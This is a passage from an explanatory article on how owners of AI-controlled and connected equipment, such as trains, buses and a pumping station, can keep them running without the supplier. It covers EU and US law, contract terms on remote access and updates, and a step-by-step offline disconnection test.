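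The owner can enforce the rule with equipment as well as a contract. If the fixed levels are stored in a PLC whose password only the utility knows, and a switch on the panel disconnects the AI, the supplier can't block the fallback.

### What the law guarantees

EU and US law gives owners rights to data, parts and updates, but almost no right to a machine that keeps working without its supplier.

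The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets the user of a connected product obtain the data the product generates and pass it to a repairer. SPS might have used such data to read a train's fault codes, but the Act would not have required Newag to unlock the train. The data can also come through the supplier's server, so access may end if the server is shut down.

Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect the availability of essential functions, even after an attack, and provide security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. Where updates install automatically, users must be able to opt out or postpone them. But an essential function may still depend on the supplier's cloud, and the Act excludes medical devices and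 type-approved road vehicles. For buses, UN Regulation No. 156 requires a vehicle to restore its earlier software or reach a safe state if an update fails, but it doesn't give the bus company a right to run the vehicle offline.

Repair law mostly doesn't cover machines such as trains. The EU's repair directive, which countries had to apply from 31 July 2026, forbids manufacturers to obstruct repairs through software or contract terms without a legitimate reason. SPS complained of such obstruction, but the directive protects consumers who own listed goods such as washing machines and phones. Railways have to rely on other law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, even if that involves disabling a function. A contract can set conditions on this but can't prohibit it altogether.

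Since 2024, the US state of Colorado has required makers of farm equipment to give owners and independent repairers parts, software, tools and manuals, including what they need to reset a security lock that a repair has triggered. Federal copyright rules also let owners bypass software locks to repair vehicles, tractors and medical devices. The current exemption lasts until October 2027 and doesn't allow anyone to sell tools for bypassing the locks, so it helps skilled owners most.

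The EU's new product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of a safety update, while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, an injured passenger could claim compensation, but a bus company couldn't recover fares it lost while its fleet stood idle. The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to keep their remote access, since they may have to pay if they don't deliver a needed safety update.

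CISA's advice on working without the supplier's cloud and on disabling AI features comes closest to a requirement for local operation, but it becomes binding only if the buyer puts it in a contract.

### Contract terms and a disconnection test

Public buyers often have more power than they use. Since 1 July 2026, Norway's procurement law has explicitly allowed buyers to set security and preparedness terms at any stage of a purchase. They could already do this, but the transport ministry says that the counties, which buy most of the country's bus services, rarely did. Movia intends to seek clearer terms on remote access, updates and security incident reporting.

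A contract for the pumping station's AI could include these terms:

- **Access:** The supplier lists every remote connection, account and command. The utility holds an administrator account and can close any connection.
- **Updates:** The utility can test, delay and reverse an update. For an urgent security fix, the parties agree a maximum delay in advance.
- **Stops:** The supplier gives a reason for any remote stop and keeps a record of it. No remote command, licence or payment dispute can disable a local stop or the fallback.
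- **Warnings:** The supplier tells the utility promptly if it learns that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action, as CISA and its partners recommend.
- **Insolvency:** An independent third party holds the source code, signing keys and manuals, and releases them if the supplier closes. The utility also keeps spare parts and a copy of the last working software.

A contract term that releases the source code if the supplier becomes insolvent gives less protection than it appears to. A utility with no programmers can do little with the code, and the release may be disputed in court. It helps to have another company rebuild the software once from the stored copy while the supplier can still answer questions.

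CISA and its partners also favour designs that send data out of a plant without giving anyone permanent access back in. The supplier can then watch for faults but can't send a stop command, and somebody on site has to install each update. That suits a pumping station with a working fallback better than a fleet of AI-driven vehicles that may need a recall within hours.

The buyer should then test these promises before making the final payment. At the pumping station, on a dry day with a technician on site and a manual pump ready, the test could run as follows:

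1. Save the settings and the PLC program, then disconnect every cable, SIM card and wireless link. Ask the supplier to confirm that it can no longer reach the station, in case there is a modem nobody listed.
2. Check that the AI either keeps working or hands over to fixed levels within the agreed time.
3. Press the emergency stop while a pump is running. Reset it, and check that nothing moves until somebody gives a separate start command.
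4. Switch off the AI and run the pumps on fixed levels, then by hand.
5. Cut the power to everything and start again from cold, still offline. Some software runs for weeks without a network but needs a login when it starts.
6. Replace a sensor and a controller with spares, without the supplier's help, and restart.
7. Leave the station offline for longer than its longest licence period, or move the clock forward on an identical test unit.
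8. Reconnect it, and check that no stored command starts a pump or overwrites the settings.

A ten-minute test would miss the 72-hour licence in the earlier example. Even the full test might miss a lock like those reported in Newag's trains, because it could depend on a date years ahead or on a particular workshop's location. The buyer can ask for an independent review of the code and a contract term that makes the supplier pay for each day a hidden lock keeps the machine idle.

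The buyer should repeat the main steps of the test after any large update, because an update can add a dependency that wasn't there on delivery. A bus company can run most of the test in a depot with one vehicle, but someone who wears an insulin pump can't safely run it, so the manufacturer has to do so on a bench and show the regulator the results.
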